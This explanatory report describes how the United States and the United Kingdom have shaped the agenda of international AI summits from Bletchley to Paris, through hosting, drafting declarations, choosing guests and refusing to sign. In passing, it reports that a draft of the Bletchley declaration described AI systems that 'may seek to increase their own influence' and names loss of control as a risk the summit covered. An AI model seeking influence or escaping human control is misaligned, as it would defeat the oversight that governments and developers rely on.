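# The United States, the United Kingdom and the Agenda of International AI Summits

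## The summit series and who can set its agenda

An AI summit is a meeting where governments discuss what to do about artificial intelligence. AI companies, researchers and campaign groups usually attend too. The host asks each government to endorse a declaration of shared aims. Endorsing it creates no legal duty.

The summit series began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The next summit will be in Geneva, on dates announced in the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates (UAE) will co-chair that summit and then host its own in 2028, according to Sharjah 24's *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026).

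| Date | Host | Official name | Approximate size | Main text and who endorsed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | AI Safety Summit | 100 people | Bletchley Declaration: 28 countries and the European Union (EU) |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Republic of Korea (Seoul), with the United Kingdom | AI Seoul Summit | 20 governments, 30 organisations | Seoul Declaration: 10 countries and the EU. Seoul Ministerial Statement: 27 countries and the EU |
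| 10–11 February 2025 | France (Paris), with India | AI Action Summit | Over 1,000 people | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI: 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| 16–20 February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | AI Impact Summit | Over 500,000 visitors | New Delhi Declaration: 88 countries and international organisations at the close |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland (Geneva), with the UAE | Geneva AI Summit | Not yet known | None yet |
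| 2028 | UAE | Not yet announced | Not yet known | None yet |

Only the sizes for Bletchley and Paris are roughly comparable. Both come from CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, a briefing by a Washington think tank. For Seoul, the UK Government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists governments and organisations but gives no headcount, and the leaders' session was virtual. The half million for New Delhi, from NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026), is a count of visitors, almost none of whom could have taken part in negotiations.

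Sources differ slightly even on the number of endorsements. The version of the Paris statement on the Prime Minister of Canada's website lists 60 names, but CSIS counted 61. For New Delhi, News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), a report by India's state broadcaster on the day after the summit closed, gives 88. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, a page on an Indian government information portal, gives 91. Late endorsements probably account for the difference. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, almost a year after the meeting, according to a note at the foot of the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

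### What existed before Bletchley

Governments already had three main places to talk about AI policy, and the same countries kept turning up in them.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich market economies, adopted a non-binding set of AI principles in May 2019. Its then 36 members endorsed them, as did Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. France and Canada then promoted the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a body for joint expert work, which started in June 2020. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, Slovenia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. In 2023, the G7 began the Hiroshima process. The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also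 takes part. Through this process, the G7 published a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI two days before the Bletchley summit opened.

The United States and the United Kingdom took part in all three of these from the start. China took part in none of them, although it accepted a version of the OECD principles through the G20. No African government was a founder of any of them. In the French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, Anne Bouverot, the French president's special envoy for the Paris summit, wrote that France was one of seven countries in all the main AI coordination mechanisms. Since the G7 is one of those mechanisms, the seven must be its members.

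One much wider agreement came in 2021, when the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. The United States was not then a member.

The fullest explanation for starting another series comes from *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo by 30 authors from universities, think tanks and Google DeepMind, several of them based in China. It argues that no existing forum dealt specifically with the most capable AI systems. This somewhat understates the work of the G7, whose Hiroshima code is explicitly about advanced AI. But the G7 is a small group that doesn't include China, and the British government wanted China at Bletchley.

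### A series without rules

Most regular summits of this size have an organisation behind them. In climate policy, governments first agreed a treaty, which set up the secretariat that now organises the yearly conferences. The AI summits, as Velasco and colleagues pointed out, began without an institution, and none has grown up around them. They have no charter, fixed membership or permanent secretariat. The G7 also has little bureaucracy, but its members and the order in which they host are well known. For the AI summits, only the next host or two are known.

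As far as the public record shows, a country becomes host by volunteering early, finding the funds and getting the current host's agreement. The summits have no membership that could vote on the choice. At Bletchley, the British government confirmed the next hosts on the first day. Switzerland's selection took longer. According to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026), the Swiss government signalled its interest, confirmed a month before the New Delhi summit that it had the money, and then had its president, Guy Parmelin, announce at that summit that Switzerland would host.

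The host decides nearly everything about a summit. It names the summit, picks the topics, invites the guests and prepares the text that others will later endorse. Velasco and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with organisers of the earlier summits, observed that the main focus of each meeting had largely followed the host country's priorities. The official names partly reflect this. CSIS took France's replacement of "Safety" with "Action" in the summit's name as the clearest sign that the subject had moved from managing risks to adopting AI.

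A host can share some of this power, as France did for Paris. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* page describes a steering committee of some 30 countries and international institutions, with India as co-chair. Co-chairing one summit and hosting another gives a country influence over two meetings. The United Kingdom hosted Bletchley and then co-chaired Seoul. India co-chaired Paris before hosting in New Delhi, and the UAE will co-chair Geneva before hosting in 2028.

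The summits have no membership roll, so even specialists can lose track of who took part. The list of endorsing countries changed between Bletchley and Seoul, although Velasco and colleagues wrote that Seoul brought together the same 28 participants as Bletchley. The official texts, all in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), show that Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul Ministerial Statement, while Mexico and New Zealand were newcomers. The lists of endorsers and attendees also differ. China is on the British list of governments taking part in Seoul but endorsed nothing there. Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria all endorsed the ministerial statement but are missing from that list. Anyone measuring a country's place in the series first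 has to decide whether to count attendance or endorsements.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, July 2026) found that the series still relied on informal governance, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat, and renewed the case for a more durable structure.

### How a country can shape a summit

Agenda-setting means deciding which questions a meeting takes up, how they are worded, and which are left out. Getting a subject mentioned is much easier than getting it onto the agenda. AI's energy use, for example, became an agenda item only when a host cared about it. In Seoul, ministers included a few lines encouraging AI developers to consider the energy and resources their systems consume. Nine months later, the host in Paris gave the subject its own discussion, which the closing statement described as a first for a summit, and participants welcomed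 a new observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency.

Hosting is therefore the most obvious means of influence, but its effect is temporary because the next host can drop the last one's priorities. The United Kingdom is the only mainly English-speaking host of any summit up to 2028. The United States hosts none of them, so any large American influence over the series must come from something other than hosting.

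A government can influence a summit through the text of its declaration, by asking for changes to a draft or refusing to sign it. A declaration has no legal force, so most of its influence comes from who signs it, and a host loses far more when a country with leading AI companies refuses than when a small state does. The United States and the United Kingdom both declined to sign in Paris. A chair can also publish a statement in its own name, which needs no other government's endorsement. The British government did this at the end of the first summit with the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

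The series also has standing bodies that work between summits, mainly the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of AI's capabilities and risks, and a network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models. The review dates from Bletchley, and the idea for the network comes from a statement that the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed in Seoul. Because the series has no secretariat, these bodies hold much of its institutional memory. Whoever funds, staffs and chairs them helps shape what ministers at the next summit accept as fact, and that influence can outlast any one host's.

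The last way a country can influence the agenda is by supplying people who attend. Governments depend on outsiders for much of what they know about advanced AI, and those outsiders come disproportionately from a few places. Half of the 18 companies and industry bodies on the British list for Seoul were American, while the list had nine universities, think tanks and other non-industry groups from the whole world. These figures can't be applied to Paris or New Delhi, because they cover only Seoul, which had the smallest guest list of the series. But they do show how a country can have a large presence at a summit without its diplomats doing anything.

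### What "Anglophone dominance" means

People who complain about Anglophone dominance in AI safety forums tend to conflate two claims. The first is that the governments of English-speaking countries, above all the United States and the United Kingdom, control what these forums do. The second is that the drafts, research and conversation are in English, which favours people who work easily in it, whatever their nationality.

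The claim about language and the claim about power can each be true without the other. A summit that the Indian government runs mostly in English is evidence for the first and against the second. If Washington gets a paragraph removed from a French draft, that shows power, whatever the language. The number of English-speaking countries also depends on the definition. Of the 28 countries that first endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, five are mainly English-speaking: Australia, Canada, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Adding the countries where English has some official status (India, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda and Singapore) brings the total to 11. Neither figure is a majority, so dominance, if it exists, must come from some countries having more influence than others, and a list of endorsing countries is poor evidence of that.

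The usual contrast is with the Global South, which some authors call the "Global Majority", meaning the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. New Delhi was the first summit of the series in the Global South by this definition, as Nolan (2026) noted in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. The Seoul summit does not count because the Republic of Korea is a rich country, and the UAE's summit in 2028 will not count either. China fits the definition because the World Bank has long classed it as middle-income, but its position in AI has very little in common with Kenya's or Rwanda's. A count of Global South participation is therefore more informative if it keeps China separate.

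The question is whether the United States and the United Kingdom dominate these forums, by which of these means, and whether it matters. The declarations bind nobody, which is a reason to doubt that it does, but Velasco and colleagues thought the summits had real effects. In Seoul, AI companies from several continents made voluntary safety commitments, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI later built on commitments from the series. If that is right, the choice of topics at a two-day meeting can affect what companies have to do years later. Some European officials were less impressed, and told CSIS after the Paris summit that they were considering asking for no more summits because that one had produced so few tangible results.

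## How the United Kingdom framed the first summits

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the first AI summit on 7 June 2023, during a visit to Washington to meet President Joe Biden. No other country was competing to hold one. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day at Bletchley Park, argued in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that without Sunak's summit there would have been none. Sunak's government could therefore choose the subject, the guests and the draft text, with no earlier meeting to follow.

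*UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, the UK government's press release for the trip, ranked Britain third in the world in AI, behind the United States and China, and argued that leaving the EU let it act more quickly. According to the release, Sunak would stress the importance of "likeminded allies and companies" developing an international framework together. The release quoted five executives praising British leadership, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Palantir, Microsoft and the British firm Faculty, but nobody from another government, a university or a charity.

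Besides hosting a summit, Sunak hoped for a global AI regulator based in Britain and a research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, according to ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces*. When reporters asked why anyone should listen to a "mid-size country", he answered that only Britain and the United States had brought together the three leading companies building large language models. He had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street the month before. Five days later, in *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) went further, saying he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation.

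No global regulator followed. A week before the summit, Sunak said Britain would not rush to regulate AI even at home, because it could not write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand.

### Narrowing the subject

In June, the summit's subject was the risks of AI "including frontier systems", which left room for nearly anything. By September it was frontier AI alone. On 4 September the UK government published five objectives to frame the discussion:

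- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need to act
- a process for continuing international collaboration on frontier AI safety
- measures that individual organisations should take
- areas for joint research, such as evaluating models and developing standards
- showing how safe development would let people everywhere use AI for good

The benefits of AI appear only in the last objective, and there they depend on safety.

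Three weeks later, the UK government published a scope document, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). The word "safety" narrowed the scope less than one might expect. Officials conceded that AI safety had no universally agreed definition, and defined it very broadly as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, including psychological or economic harm to individuals. That would easily include the harm to a worker whose employer fires her on the advice of an algorithm.

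The United Kingdom limited the first summit to frontier AI and to two of its risks. One was misuse, such as AI helping someone carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack. The other was loss of control, in which people might fail to keep advanced systems in line with their values and intentions. Officials acknowledged that AI could also cause misinformation, discrimination and mass automation, but thought existing international processes and each country's domestic policy were the best ways to deal with them. They named the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process, and at home they pointed to a British white paper on AI regulation. Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law at Newcastle University, replied that the white paper made no regulatory changes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow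 Focus*.

Some critics also thought that Britain had borrowed its subject from the companies. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI" in a white paper of 6 July 2023, and that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI then adopted it for their new industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The term was in use earlier than that, since a British government press release of 7 June mentioned "frontier AI labs". But the British definition looks much like the companies' definition, which covered models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones, except that the British version covered models that "match or exceed" them.

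With the extra word, the British wording also covered the best models already on the market. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had objected to the term "frontier model" because it left existing models outside regulation.

The scope widened slightly before the summit opened. A week beforehand, the UK government published a discussion paper that listed social harms alongside misuse and loss of control. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* lists four main kinds of risk that participants discussed at Bletchley: misuse, unexpected capabilities, loss of control, and the spread of AI through society. The last included discrimination, job losses and inequality.

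### Choosing the guests

The United Kingdom at first seemed likely to leave China out of the summit. In June, Downing Street would say only that it was inviting "like-minded" countries, Devlin (2023) reported in *Invite China to your AI summit, senior Tory MPs tell Rishi Sunak*. Two senior members of Sunak's party objected. Tobias Ellwood, who chaired the Commons defence committee, wanted China included from the start because the dangers of AI would cross borders. Alicia Kearns, who chaired the foreign affairs committee, wanted Britain to understand Chinese capabilities better and seek common standards.

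In September, James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, confirmed that Britain had invited China. He argued that the government could not protect the British public from AI's risks if it excluded one of the leading AI nations, HuffPost UK reported. The timing was awkward because news had just broken that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China, which he denied. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, thought engagement made Britain look weak. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to ask him to reconsider. According to The Independent, she argued that no reasonable person expected China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit.

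Ministers mainly answered that safety rules would not work if China had its own. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, said in City A.M.'s *UK minister* that having one method of ensuring safety for China and another for the rest of the world "would not be safe". Sunak told Truss, in a reply quoted in Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), that no serious AI strategy could leave out a leading AI power. Neither man really answered Truss's objection, which was about enforcement, though it would have carried more weight against a binding treaty.

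The invitation is also the best evidence that Britain was not simply following the United States. In October, the Biden administration tightened controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Chatham House noted an underlying expectation that Britain would move closer to the American approach. Sunak kept the invitation open anyway. Martin presumed that Sunak had first secured American consent, but gave no evidence.

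China was one of nine countries at Bletchley from outside the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. The others, according to CSIS, were Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. As host, Britain used its control of the guest list to include countries outside the usual groups of rich nations rather than smaller European ones, leaving out 21 of the EU's 27 member states.

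The summit was much less open to people outside government. The organisers planned for around 100 participants and looked for those who had "already done thinking in this area", a criterion that favours people officials already know. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, limited the corporate guests to companies "building the most powerful models", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'*. He denied shutting others out, and said the aim was to scrutinise the firms whose systems might be dangerous. Everyone else could contribute beforehand through social media question sessions and workshops. The four official workshop partners were all British: the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, a trade body.

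More than 100 unions, campaign groups and individuals told Sunak in an open letter that the summit was "a missed opportunity". Three British organisations coordinated the letter: Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'*, the signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla, the main American union federation and the International Trade Union Confederation, which represents 191 million workers in 167 countries and territories.

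The signatories objected to both the summit's subject and its guest list, which they thought were connected. They wrote that the summit concentrated on remote risks from frontier systems, and that the companies building those systems were the ones trying to shape the rules, while people already harmed by AI were left out. The signatories' examples of harm included workers sacked by algorithm and people unfairly profiled for a loan because of their postcode.

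The organisers defended the numbers on practical grounds. The venue was small, and officials wrote that the summit needed "a small and focused discussion" to achieve its objectives. This is a reasonable defence of the roundtables but a weak one of the declaration, because governments were negotiating its wording weeks before the summit. A few more trade unionists in the room would probably not have made agreement harder. The limit was not very firm either, since the UK Government put attendance at approximately 150 in its chair's summary. Even so, CSIS noted that most of the civil society groups in London that week met separately at the British Library.

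### What other governments changed

British officials circulated a draft declaration dated 16 October and aimed to settle the wording by 25 October, which gave governments roughly nine days to ask for changes. This account comes from *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023), a Bloomberg report based on a leaked copy of the draft. The report quotes passages that can be compared with the final text.

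| Point | Draft of 16 October | Declaration of 1 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of catastrophic harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Misuse and loss of control | "The most significant of these risks" | "Substantial risks may arise" from them |
| What loss of control means | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
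| Systems whose developers have special responsibility | "potentially dangerous" | "potentially harmful" |
| How people should design and use AI | "must be" safe and human-centric | "should be" safe and human-centric |

The final version kept the word "catastrophic", which was the headline Sunak wanted, but dropped "dangerous" entirely. The biggest substantive change is probably the second one in the table. The draft ranked Britain's two chosen risks above other frontier risks, while the final version only called them substantial. The final version also removed the description of AI systems seeking influence for themselves.

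The declaration, published by the UK Government, also covers much that the scope document had left to other forums. In it, governments recognised risks in housing, employment, education and justice. They listed human rights, fairness, privacy and the mitigation of bias among the issues that needed attention, and called all of them "critically important". They said that frontier AI might amplify disinformation. They also welcomed policies to help developing countries build their own AI capacity, a subject the scope document did not cover.

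It is hard to say which governments asked for which changes. Milligan and Deutsch identified only the wishes of the European Commission, which wanted a process for international collaboration on frontier AI and wanted any agreed approach to fit the EU's own AI legislation. A line allowing countries to classify risks according to their own laws would have suited the Commission well. Some of the other changes may have been British. The declaration endorses "pro-innovation" regulation, which was already the British government's name for its own approach, and the government's discussion paper shows that by late October officials had accepted that social harms should be included.

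Most of the subjects that other governments added are in the opening paragraphs, where governments recognise, welcome and affirm things. The part that sets out future work still follows Britain's agenda of frontier AI. Governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of its risks and to develop policies in response, including safety testing. For the wider harms, they pointed to existing international forums, much as the scope document had proposed in September.

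The disagreement over priorities continued at the summit. In the chair's summary, British officials recorded "a range of views" about which risks should come first, and wrote that many participants wanted to tackle current and frontier risks together. They also listed more ambitious ideas to revisit at later summits. Several people suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need legal force, and others proposed that developers should sometimes have to prove a model safe before releasing it. None of this appeared in the declaration, and the British government organized most of its account of the discussions under the five objectives it had published in September.

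### A smaller circle on the second day

All 28 countries and the EU endorsed the declaration on 1 November. On 2 November Sunak met a smaller group to discuss testing AI models, and Britain published the result as the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). It names these participants:

- **Governments:** Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU
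- **Companies:** Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI

The ten countries, all of them rich, are the G7 plus Australia, the Republic of Korea and Singapore. The 18 countries that endorsed the declaration but are not among the ten include China, India, Brazil and every African country at the summit. Four of the ten are mainly English-speaking, a larger share than on the first day.

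The companies were even less varied. In the Communications and Digital Select Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Camrose described them as mostly American, apart from Mistral AI in France. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Camrose said no Chinese companies had joined the testing agreements, at least not with Britain.

In the smaller group, the governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring that someone other than the developer evaluates frontier models before and after release. They planned to invest in their own testing capacity, work towards shared methods, and share results with other countries where a model would be used. Britain contributed its new AI Safety Institute.

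The testing statement contains more plans and shared ambitions than promises, and no company undertook in it to hold back a model that failed a test. British ministers described it as a rather firmer commitment than it was. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called it a "landmark agreement" between like-minded governments and companies. According to the chair's summary, the participants had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release.

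Political alignment explains the choice of the ten countries better than AI leadership does. Most of them had no leading AI company on the list, and China, which Sunak himself counted among the leading AI powers, was absent. The governments planned to test models with others that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities", and Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said on the first day that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions of like-minded countries. Dowden's remark appears in *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*, a Reuters report in the Indonesian newspaper Kontan.

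China was nevertheless at Bletchley that day. Its science ministry later said that Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui had attended a top-level ministerial meeting on 2 November, as The Japan Times (2023) also reported. Britain had not listed him among the participants, and he did not appear in the group photograph. The Chinese ministry declined to say why China had not agreed to the testing proposal. Reuters suggested that Britain may also have kept Wu out of sight to show a united front, or because he was junior to the others there. Britain had got China's name on a general text but kept it off the one about testing.

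Martin, who thought the summit a success overall, described the second-day agreement as one between a "western subset" of governments and American technology companies. That isn't quite right, since Japan, the Republic of Korea and Singapore also took part. But he worried more that most of the world's governments would not go along with what risked looking like "an Anglo-American discussion". He expected Nigeria, Brazil and India to want a greater say. All three had endorsed the declaration but were not in the smaller group.

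### What Britain kept in Seoul

Britain had planned a series of summits from the beginning and, according to Milligan and Deutsch, wanted follow-up meetings every six months. Camrose told the Lords committee on 28 November 2023, less than four weeks after Bletchley, that Britain's new AI Safety Institute was already working on the Korean summit.

Britain also stayed on as co-host. Sunak and the Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, chaired the leaders' session together in May 2024, and British and Korean ministers jointly chaired the next day's meeting. The Korean government changed the emphasis by dropping "Safety" from the summit's name, and leaders adopted a declaration on "safe, innovative and inclusive" AI, which added two aims to Britain's original aim of safety.

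The Seoul summit largely kept Bletchley's division between a smaller and a larger group of countries. The ten countries behind the leaders' Seoul Declaration were the same ten in the Bletchley testing statement, and a larger group endorsed the ministers' text. The smaller group's leaders spoke first in Seoul, whereas the larger group had come first at Bletchley. China had been part of that larger group but endorsed neither Seoul text.

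The British and Korean governments also announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted at the start of the summit. These went well beyond the testing statement. Each company agreed to assess the severe risks of its frontier models and to set thresholds above which it would consider a risk intolerable. It also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, and their effect depended largely on how strict each company made its own thresholds.

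Nine of the 16 companies were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from the Republic of Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. The group was wider than at Bletchley. It included no independent British company, so Britain's part in the commitments came from its government's role as co-host.

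The companies undertook to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris. Britain would not host or co-chair that summit, but the deadline gave frontier AI safety a place in the summit's calendar. Only the Seoul summit kept roughly to the six-monthly schedule.

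## How the United States influences summits it does not host

Sunak's government could shape Bletchley because it sent the invitations and wrote the first draft of the declaration. The United States has never had those powers at a summit in the series. Instead, it has exerted influence by making its own announcements during summits, bargaining over declarations or refusing to sign them, and using its control over the most advanced AI models.

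### American announcements in the week of Bletchley

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. On 1 November his commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told delegates at Bletchley that the United States would set up its own AI safety institute, and Vice President Kamala Harris announced it the same day in a speech at the US embassy in London. Sunak had announced a British institute the week before and called it the world's first.

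Harris (2023) questioned the summit's focus in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. She agreed that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity's existence, but asked whether the threat was not also existential for an old man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, or for a family when biased facial recognition puts a young father in prison. She proposed that AI safety cover the "full spectrum" of risk, from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and communities.

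Harris and British officials disagreed less about the definition of safety than it sounded. British officials had also defined it to include harm to individuals, but then left most of those harms to other forums. Harris wanted governments to treat those harms as part of the same problem as bioweapons, much as the unions and campaign groups had asked in their open letter to Sunak.

The two governments differed more clearly on regulation. Sunak had just said that Britain would not rush to regulate. Harris called the voluntary promises that AI companies had made to the White House an initial step, and wanted legislation to follow. She argued that without strong government oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of the public. She said Biden's order would also require AI developers to give the US government the results of their safety tests. The testing statement that Sunak published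 the next day was voluntary. Most of the companies it named were American, so their firmer obligation came from the US government.

The White House published a long list of other measures alongside the speech. It included draft rules for federal agencies that use AI, a declaration on military AI supported by 31 other countries, and a call for international standards for identifying AI-generated content. Ten foundations also committed more than $200 million, some of it to support international rules on AI. Sunak had wanted Britain to be the home of global regulation, but Harris said the administration intended its domestic policies to serve as "a model for global policy".

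Both governments denied that they were competing. A British official told Bloomberg that Washington had told London about its institute months earlier, and that the announcement was supposed to coincide with the summit (*Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety*, 2023). Sunak called the American institute "a very welcome development". Harris praised his "great leadership" in bringing governments together (*Remarks by Vice President Harris in Press Gaggle*, 2023).

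A White House official said Kamala Harris's speech was intended to "re-assert US global leadership on AI", Stickings reported in *Kamala Harris launches US push to shape AI 'in the public interest'*. Bloomberg reported that Harris spoke away from Bletchley to get more press attention. Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, thought the United States had "definitely cut across the summit" and called the timing insensitive.

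These accounts are compatible, since a government can warn the host about an announcement and still take some of the host's publicity. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who attended the summit, told Axios (2023) that he found more unity than he expected, and none of the usual squabbling over immediate and existential harms. The speech probably contributed little to this unity, because British officials had aimed to settle the declaration's wording a week before Harris spoke.

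The United States could compete with the British summit for attention partly because its AI industry is so large. Britain's AI companies attracted $4.4 billion of investment in 2022, less than a tenth of the American figure, according to Bloomberg. American announcements would have been news in any week, but holding them until the week of the summit put American policy in front of an audience that Britain had assembled.

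### The Paris drafts and the reported American conditions

EU records show much of the drafting of the statement for the Paris summit in February 2025, because the European Commission had to show drafts to EU governments before it could endorse one. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists discussions on 14, 21 and 31 January, and a final version on 4 February that took account of those governments' comments. The Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all of them had approved it by the evening of 6 February. President Trump returned to office during this process, on 20 January.

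Any bargaining in the last twelve days barely changed the text of the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). A leaked draft dated 30 January, published in *Leaked*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, is almost word for word the same as the final version. A copy dated 7 February, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has a different sentence about other forums for AI governance, but the final version returns to the January wording.

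The drafters had made bigger cuts earlier. *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (Hersey, 2025) describes a draft in which governments committed themselves to "a clear monitoring" of progress on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul. By 30 January, governments only noted those commitments, and the drafters had also cut the work of the network of AI safety institutes from the text. Hersey did not report who asked for these changes. The new American administration may have, but the French organisers had their own reasons. Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer.

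*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the London defence think tank RUSI, cites a report in The Times during the summit that the United States had insisted that the statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the UN. This account is second-hand, and the American conditions are not documented.

If Washington did set these conditions, they had little effect on the final text. The statement does not mention existential risk, but neither did the draft of 30 January. France did not give way on the other two points. Governments made it a priority to keep AI "sustainable for people and the planet", welcomed the observatory on AI's energy use, and reaffirmed their commitment to start a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel. France may have had little room to negotiate by then anyway, because a substantial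 change would probably have meant going back to all 27 EU governments.

### Two refusals in Paris

Vice President JD Vance addressed the summit on 11 February. *Remarks* (Vance, 2025) documents the American position on AI much better than the American position on the statement. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He promised that American AI would remain the "gold standard", warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and said he would like to see a "deregulatory flavor" in the summit's conversations. He complained about two EU laws, the Digital Services Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). He said the United States "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies.

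Neither of those laws appears in the Paris statement. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, nevertheless explained Washington's refusal by quoting the speech, since the administration had offered little else to quote. According to heise's *AI summit in Paris*, Politico reported that the United States objected to the statement's wording about "sustainable" and "inclusive" AI. CSIS listed similar objections and added that the United States reportedly thought the text emphasized multilateralism too much.

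Days before the summit, Transformer had already doubted that the Trump administration would sign a text about diversity, inclusivity and sustainability. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK's AI Safety Institute, told the site that if the United States declined, Britain should strongly consider declining too.

Britain declined to sign the declaration and, unlike the United States, officially gave its reasons. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a government spokesperson said Britain agreed with much of the declaration but objected that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with harder questions of national security. Lord Vallance, a minister, repeated the point about clarity in a written answer two weeks later (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), and another minister,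 Twycross (2025), repeated it in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July.

Other British explanations were vaguer. Downing Street said the text did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security" (LBC, *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*, 2025). The AI minister said there were areas "we didn't quite agree with" (Figueiredo and Hersey, *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*, 2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with.

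The complaint about national security has some substance. The Bletchley summit had dealt with AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological attacks, and the Paris statement mentions neither. Nobody could have expected it to cover weapons systems, though, because a footnote limits it to civil uses of AI, as at previous summits. The complaint about governance is weaker. The statement gives little detail on how the UN dialogue would work, but summit declarations are usually thin on such detail, and Britain had endorsed them before.

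The obvious alternative explanation is that Britain followed the United States. According to some press reports, summarised by heise, London thought a joint declaration made sense only if the leading AI nation supported it. Downing Street denied this. "This isn't about the US", a spokesperson said. The Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI* reports that Starmer's spokesperson also claimed to be unaware of the American reasons or position. That is hard to believe, because journalists had been writing about the American position for days.

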